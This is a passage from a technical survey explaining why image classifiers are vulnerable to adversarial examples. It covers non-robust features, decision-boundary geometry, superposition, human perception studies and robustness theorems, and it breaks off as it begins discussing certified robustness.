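|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Changing only the training pictures raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. The vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. The gain is still much smaller than that from adversarial training, and it is fragile. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5 for a network trained this way. In the L-infinity norm at 4/255, one such network kept 12.37%.

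### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ

It is robustly useful if, for some γ > 0, it remains useful under the worst allowed perturbation of each picture:

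average of [ minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its worst-case average is negative, so the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

The earlier two-class problem contains both kinds of feature. The average of the 10,000 weak features, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.95, which an L-infinity budget of 0.06 reduces to −0.95. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, which the same budget reduces only to 0.84. Ordinary training does not favour the strong feature, because any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss.

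This would also explain transfer. Two networks trained on pictures from the same source can both learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns misleads both. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the fixed-target pictures, which they had computed with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these pictures were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Five architectures are a small sample, but the results could have contradicted the explanation and did not.

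### Could the new network have learned something else?

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that random relabelling might also teach a network visible features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can change by 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature is unrelated to the label. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in those labelled "dog", which is enough for a network to learn what the feature means. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy.

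Leakage cannot explain the fixed-target result, because every cat labelled "dog" in that dataset still has a feature value of about 0.9. A network that relied on this feature would learn to associate high values with "dog" and would misclassify ordinary cats. The 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the higher 63.3%.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) reports a similar effect without perturbations. A network trained on unaltered pictures, all with wrong labels, could still classify the original test set. Wallace sees the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that such errors can contain useful information. A moderately accurate model might label a horse on grass "frog" because the background is green, and a network trained on that mistake learns an association that often holds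 for real frogs. In their view, the second network learns the first network's features in both experiments, and it can classify new pictures only if those features are useful.

### Perturbations that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, computed perturbations that fool one network but contain almost nothing that another can learn. The attack uses the network it is trying to fool and ten others, all with the same architecture and trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. With t as the target class and y as the correct one, it solves

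minimise over δ: loss(θ, x + δ, t) + average over the ten others of loss(θ<sub>i</sub>, x + δ, y)

The perturbation must move the attacked network's output towards t while the other ten networks still classify the image as y. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The table gives the results for an L-infinity bound of 8/255.

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
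|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers after training on the attacked pictures | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Shifted answers after training on the attacked pictures | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With the new attack, the second network learned to match the visible objects with their shifted labels, as a person would have done from the same pictures. Adversarial examples can therefore be simply errors of one network. Even with ordinary PGD, the second network gave the shifted class more often than the correct one, whereas Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse. With an L2 budget of 2.5, it gave the correct class slightly more often (33.2% against 27.3%). How much a network relies on the perturbations evidently depends on the attack's settings.

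Engstrom and colleagues accept that such errors exist, but they claim that useful features cause some adversarial examples, so fixing a network's errors will not remove every adversarial example. They also point out that their explanation of transfer predicts perturbations that do not transfer and from which a network can learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that use non-robust features.

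Nakkiran also constructed a problem whose data contain no obvious brittle pattern. The pictures are all black or all white, with slightly noisy pixels and 10% of the labels flipped. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier resists changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Pixel changes of 0.01 were then enough to change its classification of almost every test picture. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

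Nakkiran also argues that the formal definition is too broad, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one with the same values on the data, so every dataset contains non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition includes cases they did not intend, such as a useful robust feature mixed with a useless brittle one. The experiment would still exclude that mixture, because an attack on it would alter only the useless part, and a network trained on the resulting images would not classify ordinary pictures correctly.

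### Features that help only one kind of training

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features help with anything besides predicting labels. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them with four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion training teaches it to remove noise. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and compared its accuracy with that of the same method on ordinary pictures.

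The robust dataset gave 79.1% of the accuracy obtained from ordinary pictures under the method that suited it least, while the non-robust dataset gave 30.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 67.2% and 13.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training rather than real features.

This finding does not contradict the experiment with mislabelled images. Ilyas and colleagues defined a useful feature as one that predicts the label, and a method that never receives labels may not learn a faint pattern that has no other use. The finding does narrow what "useful" means. It also shows that transfer is limited, since attacks transferred well between three different architectures trained on labels but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

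### Decision boundaries close to the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had proposed a geometric cause that requires no hidden information in the perturbations. They were dissatisfied with the linear explanation, in which many small changes to pixels add up to a large change in the classifier's score, because more pixels give the attacker more changes to add up but also make the original score larger. When they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier were about as noticeable as before.

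Their own explanation starts from the fact that photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures, roughly a thin surface. A decision boundary must separate the classes on that surface, but away from the surface it can run in any direction. If the boundary tilts until it lies almost along the surface, every photograph is close to the boundary.

Suppose that each input has two coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. The classifiers x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂, which decide by the sign of the result, both label every input correctly. The first classifier's boundary is at a distance of 1 from every input. The second classifier's boundary is tilted, so its distance from every input is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, and the shortest way across is almost entirely along x₂. Measuring accuracy on this data would not reveal the tilt.

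Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. In linear classifiers, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the tilt and weakened the adversarial examples, so they attributed the strongest examples to overfitting.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir et al., 2021) describes how training could produce such a boundary. Early in training, the boundary quickly moves close to the surface that contains the pictures. It then slowly forms shallow bulges, or dimples, that put each training picture on the correct side. Because the bulges are shallow, a small step off the surface crosses the boundary. That step would look like noise rather than the target class.

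If perturbations only move images off the surface of real pictures, in directions where real pictures hardly vary, a network trained on them should learn nothing about real pictures. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this prediction, but those from ordinary PGD do not. Nakkiran suggests that the gradient has one part along the surface, which carries features of the target class, and another that points off it. PGD follows both parts, while Nakkiran's attack, which uses ten extra networks, is designed to follow only the second. If Nakkiran is right, the geometric accounts and the features account describe different parts of the same perturbation.

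### Features that share the same neurons

Another explanation concerns how a network stores its features. Many researchers treat a feature inside a network as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 512 values has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, yet the ResNet-18 classifier uses such a layer to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has strength a<sub>i</sub> and direction v<sub>i</sub>, of length 1, then reading feature j gives

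a<sub>j</sub> + sum over every other feature i of a<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>)

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and the attacker can raise each by 0.05, together they add 0.5 to the target's reading, ten times what the attacker could add by raising the target feature alone.

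Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made networks store fewer features, and the ordinary networks they compared had about twice as much interference as the robust ones.

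The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct, because Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in them. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's values using a few features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, and Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. They also think interference could explain the mislabelled-image result, since a perturbation would combine traces of many useful features, but they did not test this.

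Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built an artificial task in which they could compute the true class after any perturbation. In a two-layer linear network with a narrow middle layer, the best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is

δ proportional to W<sub>e</sub>ᵀ(w<sub>k</sub> − w<sub>j</sub>)

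where W<sub>e</sub> holds the first layer's weights, and w<sub>j</sub> and w<sub>k</sub> are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. PGD found almost the same perturbations, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is a weak test, because the formula is simply the input gradient of the difference between two logits, which PGD follows anyway. A more telling result came from widening the middle layer until every class had its own direction. In 1,000 attempts, no attack then changed the network's answer without also changing the true class.

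They also tested transfer by changing which classes tended to appear together in the training data. When the classes were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the data fixed the order of all the classes, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues also trace transfer to shared data, but they explain it by the features themselves, while here it depends on how the networks arrange them.

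Stevinson and colleagues tested the role of interference on real images by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with a narrow layer before the logits. They checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack moved the logits of the classes it was not aimed at. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded on the wider networks, so this kind of overlap cannot be the only reason attacks work. The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

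Their results also complicate the advice to penalise large weights. In networks without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty made the internal values occupy fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Tanay and Griffin had found that such a penalty weakened attacks on linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because the correlation measures which directions an attack uses, not how large the attack has to be.

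### Do the perturbations affect people?

If perturbations contain real information about the target class, people might respond to that information too. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the labels machines give to conspicuous "fooling" images, such as patterns that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers.

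Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used perturbed photographs instead. They computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred the picture as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by at most 32 steps out of 255, which was enough to notice but too little to change what the picture showed. Each of 38 viewers saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then patterns that interrupted further visual processing, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but broke its match with the picture. They concluded that the perturbations influenced the viewers' choices.

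*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect for an experiment with this design and the same number of viewers. The error rate was higher for the attacked pictures than for those with upside-down perturbations, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d, which expresses the difference in standard deviations, was 0.66. Some of the difference may arise because the perturbations hide important details. When other viewers had unlimited time to distinguish cats from dogs, they still made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

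Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with no time limit and with perturbations limited to between 2 and 16 steps. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class that the photograph didn't show. They might be asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. In other rounds, the question named the other class. A general loss of picture quality cannot explain why people's preference would change with the question.

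At a budget of 2, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The effect was small (d = 0.18) but statistically reliable. A neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time. Over all four budgets, people's preference was 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

People would have no reason to favour the target class if a perturbation only exploited an error peculiar to one network's weights, so these results support the view that some perturbations carry information about that class. But the main experiments used perturbations computed against several networks together, which favours perturbations that transfer between networks. Nakkiran's attack used several networks to find perturbations that don't transfer, and there is no reason to expect these to influence people in the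 same way.

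## Theorems on random networks and on networks that fit noisy data

The explanations so far rest on experiments with particular networks and datasets. Mathematicians have also proved that adversarial examples must exist under certain assumptions. Some of these theorems are about networks with random weights. Others show that a network with too few parameters can fit noisy data only by becoming very sensitive to small changes in some inputs.

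### Random weights

A linear classifier f(x) = w·x decides by the sign of its output. Suppose each of its d weights is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so that w has a length close to 1. For any input x of length √d, the output then follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so its size is usually around 1. The gradient is w, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, which is also around 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55, so changing the input by about 2% of its length is enough to flip the answer. For an input of any length, the distance is about ‖x‖/√d.

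The distance is short because a random weight vector w is nearly perpendicular to any fixed input, while the attacker can choose δ to point along w.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) extended this result to ReLU networks with random weights, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. Such a layer can produce every output of a certain small length from inputs of length at most 1, even after the ReLUs have switched off a large share of its inputs. Applying this to each layer in turn shows that the gradient cannot become small anywhere near x. The output is at most about √(ln d), so an attacker who follows the gradient soon pushes it past zero.

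Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, dropped the requirement for narrowing layers in two-layer networks and showed that a single gradient step is enough. Their network has k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · sum over i of a<sub>i</sub> ψ(w<sub>i</sub>·x)

Each a<sub>i</sub> is +1 or −1 at random, each w<sub>i</sub> is a random vector of length about 1, and ψ is the activation, such as ReLU. With ReLU and an input of length √d, the squared output and the squared length of the gradient both average 1/2. If the network were linear, the distance to the boundary would again be about 1.

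The rest of the proof shows that the network is nearly linear over such a distance. With a smooth activation, a step of length R changes the gradient by only about R/√d, up to logarithmic factors. With ReLU, the gradient jumps at every kink, but a short step crosses few of them. When d is 3,072, a step of length 1 at right angles to the input turns it by about one degree, which switches about 0.6% of the units on or off if the step's direction is unrelated to the weights. The attacker's direction does depend on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues had to bound the change in the gradient for all directions at once. They did this by proving a bound on a fine grid of directions and showing that little can change between neighbouring grid points.

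In their experiments on random networks with one hidden layer, a gradient step flipped the sign for all 10,000 samples once d and k were above 50. Deeper networks, with up to six hidden layers, needed larger d and k. They also note that in the ReLU case the attacker can step along the sum of all a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>, which does not depend on x. A random network therefore has universal perturbations, like the ones Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for trained networks.

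Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. The limit on depth matters because, as they also showed, if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random ReLU network computes almost the same output for every input, so an attacker cannot flip it.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any continuous activation. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient. The values in the first layer depend on each weight vector only through its component along the input x. The rest of the vector is random and independent of that component, so they could calculate how the output changes when the input moves.

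### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Such a layer contains far fewer random numbers than a fully connected one, so the earlier proofs do not carry over. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that the distance is still about ‖x‖/√d. For a given input, they show that three facts hold with high probability, where a and C are constants that do not depend on the size of the picture:

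1. The output is at most a in size.
2. The gradient at x has a length of at least C.
3. Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most C/3.

The second and third facts together keep the gradient's length at 2C/3 or more throughout that neighbourhood. An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C can therefore change the output by at least

(2a/C) · (2C/3) = 4a/3

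This is more than a, so the sign flips. For example, if a is 2 and C is 0.5, the attacker travels a distance of 8 and changes the output by at least 2.67. A slightly longer argument replaces the path with a single step.

The third fact is the hardest to prove. Moving the input changes the slopes of the activations, and later layers could magnify the effect. Daniely and Mehalel rule this out by proving that a random convolutional layer stretches no vector by more than a constant factor. A Fourier transform splits the layer into small random matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and standard results bound how much each matrix can stretch a vector. Daniely and Mehalel also show that the entries of the gradient shrink as the picture grows, which reduces the total effect of the changed slopes.

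They assume that the activation is twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. The number of layers must stay fixed as the picture grows. The number of channels, or values stored at each position, must not increase too much from one layer to the next. Common image classifiers may break this last condition. ResNet-18, for example, starts with three colour channels and ends with 512.

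### Do trained networks behave like random ones?

Random weights describe a network before training. The DeepFool measurements reported earlier allow a rough comparison with trained ones.

| Classifier | 1/√d | Average DeepFool perturbation, as a share of the picture's length |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 3.6% | 20% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.26% | 0.19% |

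The two colour-picture networks come close to 1/√d, while the MNIST network is more than five times as robust. This is weak evidence either way, because the theorems contain unspecified constants and the three tasks differ in much more than dimension.

Changing d while keeping the task the same is more informative. For the linear classifier above, the distance to the boundary divided by ‖x‖ is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between w and x. With random weights this ratio is about 1/√d, so enlarging a digit from 28 to 200 pixels a side should shrink the relative perturbation about sevenfold. Tanay and Griffin enlarged digits in this way and found no such shrinkage for a trained linear classifier. Training had made the weights resemble the differences between digits, and those differences grow with the image.

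Adversarial training also shows that the weights matter. A typical CIFAR-10 picture has a length ‖x‖ of about 29, so ‖x‖/√d is about 0.5. Under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5, the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues still classified 70.9% of pictures correctly. The theorems do not rule out such a network. They show only that random weights are extremely unlikely to produce one, and training can still find it.

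Bartlett and colleagues did not determine whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur's gradient measurements suggest that they do not, at least over the length of a fast gradient sign attack, so near-linearity cannot fully explain why one step fools trained networks.

A few theorems cover trained weights. Montanari and Wu cite one for two-layer ReLU networks that classify all their training examples correctly, but it applies only when the number of examples is at most √d, where d is the number of input values. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the limit is 55 examples.

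Some of the initial randomness can also survive training. The gradient for a first-layer unit's weights is a weighted sum of training inputs, so if all the inputs lie in a linear subspace, plain gradient descent never changes the part of the weights at right angles to it. An attacker can use this leftover random part, which may also explain the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) studies such data.

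### Concentration of measure

Other theorems hold for any classifier and put all the assumptions on the inputs. They use a property called isoperimetry. A distribution of inputs has it, with constant c, if every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L satisfies

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

A smooth function of many variables is almost constant over nearly all inputs. Inputs whose d coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve with variance 1/d satisfy this condition with c = 1, and their typical length is 1. Points spread evenly over a sphere also satisfy it, with a similar constant.

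To apply this to a classifier, let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because moving the input by some distance changes f by at most that much. It equals 0 on the errors themselves. If m is its average and 1% of inputs are errors, then f lies at least m below its average at least 1% of the time, so

0.01 ≤ 2 exp(−dm²/2), which gives m ≤ √(2 ln 200 / d)

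When d is 3,072 and the classifier is right 99% of the time, m is at most 0.059, so the average distance from an input to an error is at most about 6% of the input's length. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the limit on m only to 0.097.

Montanari and Wu trace increasingly general versions of this argument to three papers from 2018. *Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, deals with high-dimensional spheres. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, assumes that a smooth generative model produces the inputs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, proves results for classes on the sphere and in the cube.

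Daniely and Schacham object that if every possible classifier has errors near most inputs, then so do people, yet adversarial examples are interesting because people classify them correctly. Montanari and Wu add that the argument shows only that errors are nearby, not why one gradient step finds them. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) develops a general theory around this distinction between whether a nearby error exists and whether an attack can reach it.

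Photographs are also far from evenly spread. If the full set of CIFAR-10 pictures satisfied isoperimetry with c = 1 in all 3,072 dimensions, the same calculation for a class containing a tenth of them would put the average picture's distance from that class at no more than 4.4% of the picture's length. The average cat picture would then be almost indistinguishable from some truck picture. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* argues that real image classes are much better separated than this. The isoperimetry argument could still hold within one class, where it would place misclassified cat pictures close to correctly classified ones. How close depends on how many independent ways cat pictures vary, which is hard to estimate.

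### Fitting noise with too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, used the same property to relate a model's sensitivity to its number of parameters. Their model learns from n examples, each with a label between −1 and 1 that is partly random. Let σ² be the average squared error of the best possible predictor, which is entirely due to this noise. A model whose training error is lower than σ² by some margin ε must have fitted part of the noise. With high probability over the choice of examples, every such model with p parameters satisfies, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

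Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images, so nd is about 154 million. The table is for inputs of length about 1 and leaves out the factor ε/σ and the constants.

| Parameters p | √(nd/p) | Shortest distance over which the output could go from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (p = n) | 55 | 0.036 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 154 million (p = nd) | 1 | 2 |

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n labels, but a smooth fit takes about d times as many.

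The proof starts with a function f, chosen independently of the data, and labels set to +1 or −1 by coin toss. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of these values. By isoperimetry with c = 1, f takes that value with probability at most 2 exp(−d/(2L²)). When L is 1 and d is 3,072, this is about e<sup>−1535</sup>, so f has practically no chance of matching even one label with that value. When L is 55, the bound is greater than 1 and rules out nothing. About half of the n labels have the unlikely value, so the chance that f fits the whole dataset is at most roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.

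A model class contains many functions, and training can pick whichever fits best. For a list of N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²). A network has infinitely many possible weight settings, so Bubeck and Sellke use a grid of parameter values fine enough that every version of the network is close to one on the grid. If the grid has 1,000 values per parameter, then N is 1,000<sup>p</sup> and ln N is about 6.9p. A fit becomes plausible only when ln N is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

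The covering argument works only if the weights are bounded, because an unlimited range would need infinitely many grid points. Bubeck and Sellke allow weights up to a fixed power of n and d. Some limit is necessary because the digits of a single huge parameter could encode a choice among a very long list of functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that does this, with a very artificial activation, and the law fails for it.

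The bound is also close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly more than 1 apart. A model can therefore place a smooth bump of radius 1 on each training point, whose height is the point's label, and no bump reaches another training point. The model stores the points and labels as n(d + 1) numbers, and its Lipschitz constant does not grow with n or d.

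These results concern models that fit noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before that point could avoid the conclusion. In Nakkiran's experiment with flipped labels, for example, early stopping gave a robust classifier. The same condition explains an apparent conflict with the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where more training data improved robustness although a larger n raises the bound. With 300 million pictures and as many parameters, √(nd/p) is again 55, but a network trained on that much data may never fit its noise.

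Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with real networks, in what they call a "highly speculative" discussion. In the MNIST experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Digits vary in far fewer independent ways than their 784 pixels could, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension of between 15 and 150. The law then predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, the prediction depends almost entirely on the effective dimension, which nobody knows well. Bubeck and Sellke guess that it is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values, which gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the networks then trained for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40, which with 14 million pictures gives only 560 million parameters,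 a size those networks had already reached.

### Kinks that cannot cancel

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had earlier conjectured that a two-layer network with m hidden units that fits n random labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/m), however large its weights. Such a network has about md parameters, so this bound agrees with √(nd/p). *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved the conjecture, up to a logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation. The result holds for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere or from a Gaussian distribution.

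Shmalo could not put a grid on unlimited weights, so he put one on the functions that the network can compute. The danger was that two enormous weights might cancel and leave a smooth function that no finite grid of moderate weights captures. Each ReLU unit has its kink along a hyperplane, and units with the same hyperplane can cancel, so Shmalo first merges them. He then takes a point on one kink hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Close to that point, every other unit is linear, so crossing the hyperplane changes the slope by exactly α, the coefficient of the one unit whose kink is there. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, the slope lies between −L and L on both sides, and therefore

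|α| ≤ 2L

The function 1000 ReLU(t) − 1000 ReLU(t − 0.001) illustrates this. Beyond t = 0.001, the two large terms nearly cancel and leave a constant value of 1. But between t = 0 and t = 0.001 the function has slope 1,000, so its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, which reflects the size of the coefficients. Since every coefficient is bounded in terms of L, a finite grid is enough, and the rest of the proof proceeds much as before.

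The logarithm weakens the bound considerably at practical sizes. A network with 16 hidden units has about 50,000 first-layer weights for CIFAR-10-sized inputs. With 50,000 examples, √(n/m) is about 56, but the proved bound is about 12, before its unspecified constant. The method also doesn't extend directly to smooth activations, because without kinks, two units with huge opposite weights and slightly different inputs can cancel almost perfectly everywhere.

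### What the data must look like

Isoperimetry requires extreme values to be as rare as in a bell curve. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) weakens this assumption. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave. Bell curves are log-concave, and so is the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. For suitably scaled log-concave inputs, a smooth function still stays close to its average, but the probability of a large deviation of size t falls only exponentially in t, rather than in t².

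Peter obtains the same law when p times a logarithmic factor, plus a term for the desired confidence, is at most 61n. For general log-concave data, the bound is weaker by a further factor of √(ln d). A newly announced proof of the KLS conjecture, a problem in high-dimensional geometry, removes this factor.

With 50,000 examples, the condition on Q allows at most about 790,000 parameters, far fewer than nd. For larger models, the bound shrinks by an additional factor of about √(n/Q), and Peter constructs log-concave data for which this loss occurs when Q is much larger than n. For large d, the weaker bound implies only that a smooth fit needs at least about n√d parameters, instead of nd.

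Without a concentration assumption, the law is much weaker for high-dimensional data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound of order n<sup>1/d</sup> for any data in a bounded region, however many parameters the model has. For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004. The paper also proves a bound of order √(n/p) for models with bounded weights, which equals 1 when p = n. The 55 in the table therefore comes entirely from assuming that the data spread out in thousands of dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem allows a mixture of several isoperimetric groups, such as one per class. Their proof can also use the dimension of a curved surface that contains the data if the surface meets certain conditions, but no one has shown that photographs meet them.

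### From a steep function to an error near a picture

A large Lipschitz constant means that the function is steep somewhere, but possibly far from any picture that matters. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit all the noisy labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. It could do this with a narrow spike at each training point and an almost flat surface elsewhere. Almost no new picture would be near a spike, so an attacker who starts from a new picture might find nothing to exploit.

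The constant also depends on the scale of the scores. As defensive distillation showed, larger logits need not move the boundary. For this reason, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replaced it with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite collection of classifiers, with the logarithm of its size in the role of p. A classifier that fits the training labels better than any in the collection can predict new ones has an average distance of at most about

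√(p/(nd))

again leaving out constants. For inputs of length about 1, this is 0.018 when p = n and 1 when p = nd. It is much closer to what an attacker cares about, but it still assumes isoperimetry and a classifier that fits noise. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances, as the formula predicts.

Even a smooth fit to noisy labels doesn't guarantee good performance under attack. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider a model with Lipschitz constant L and training error R, and an attacker with an L2 budget of ρ. They prove that the model's error on new attacked inputs exceeds its error on attacked training inputs by at least

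σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the difference is at least 0.21. Smoothness keeps the training error under attack low, but no model can predict the noise in new labels.

Extra parameters don't guarantee smoothness either. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues of random-feature models, in which the first layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models remain fragile no matter how many parameters they have.

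## Proofs of robustness, and the rounding errors that break them

A defender can use a network's own equations to check whether its answer changes near a particular picture, which general theorems cannot establish. If a program rules out an error in every activation pattern within the perturbation budget, the result is a certificate, a proof that no change within that budget causes an error. This search is slower than computing a Lipschitz certificate, but it can prove robustness over much larger distances.

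### A ReLU as a yes-or-no choice

A linear-programming solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints, and it can handle many thousands of variables. Weighted sums fit this format directly, but a ReLU does not, because it follows one formula above zero and another below. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1. If the pre-activation z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

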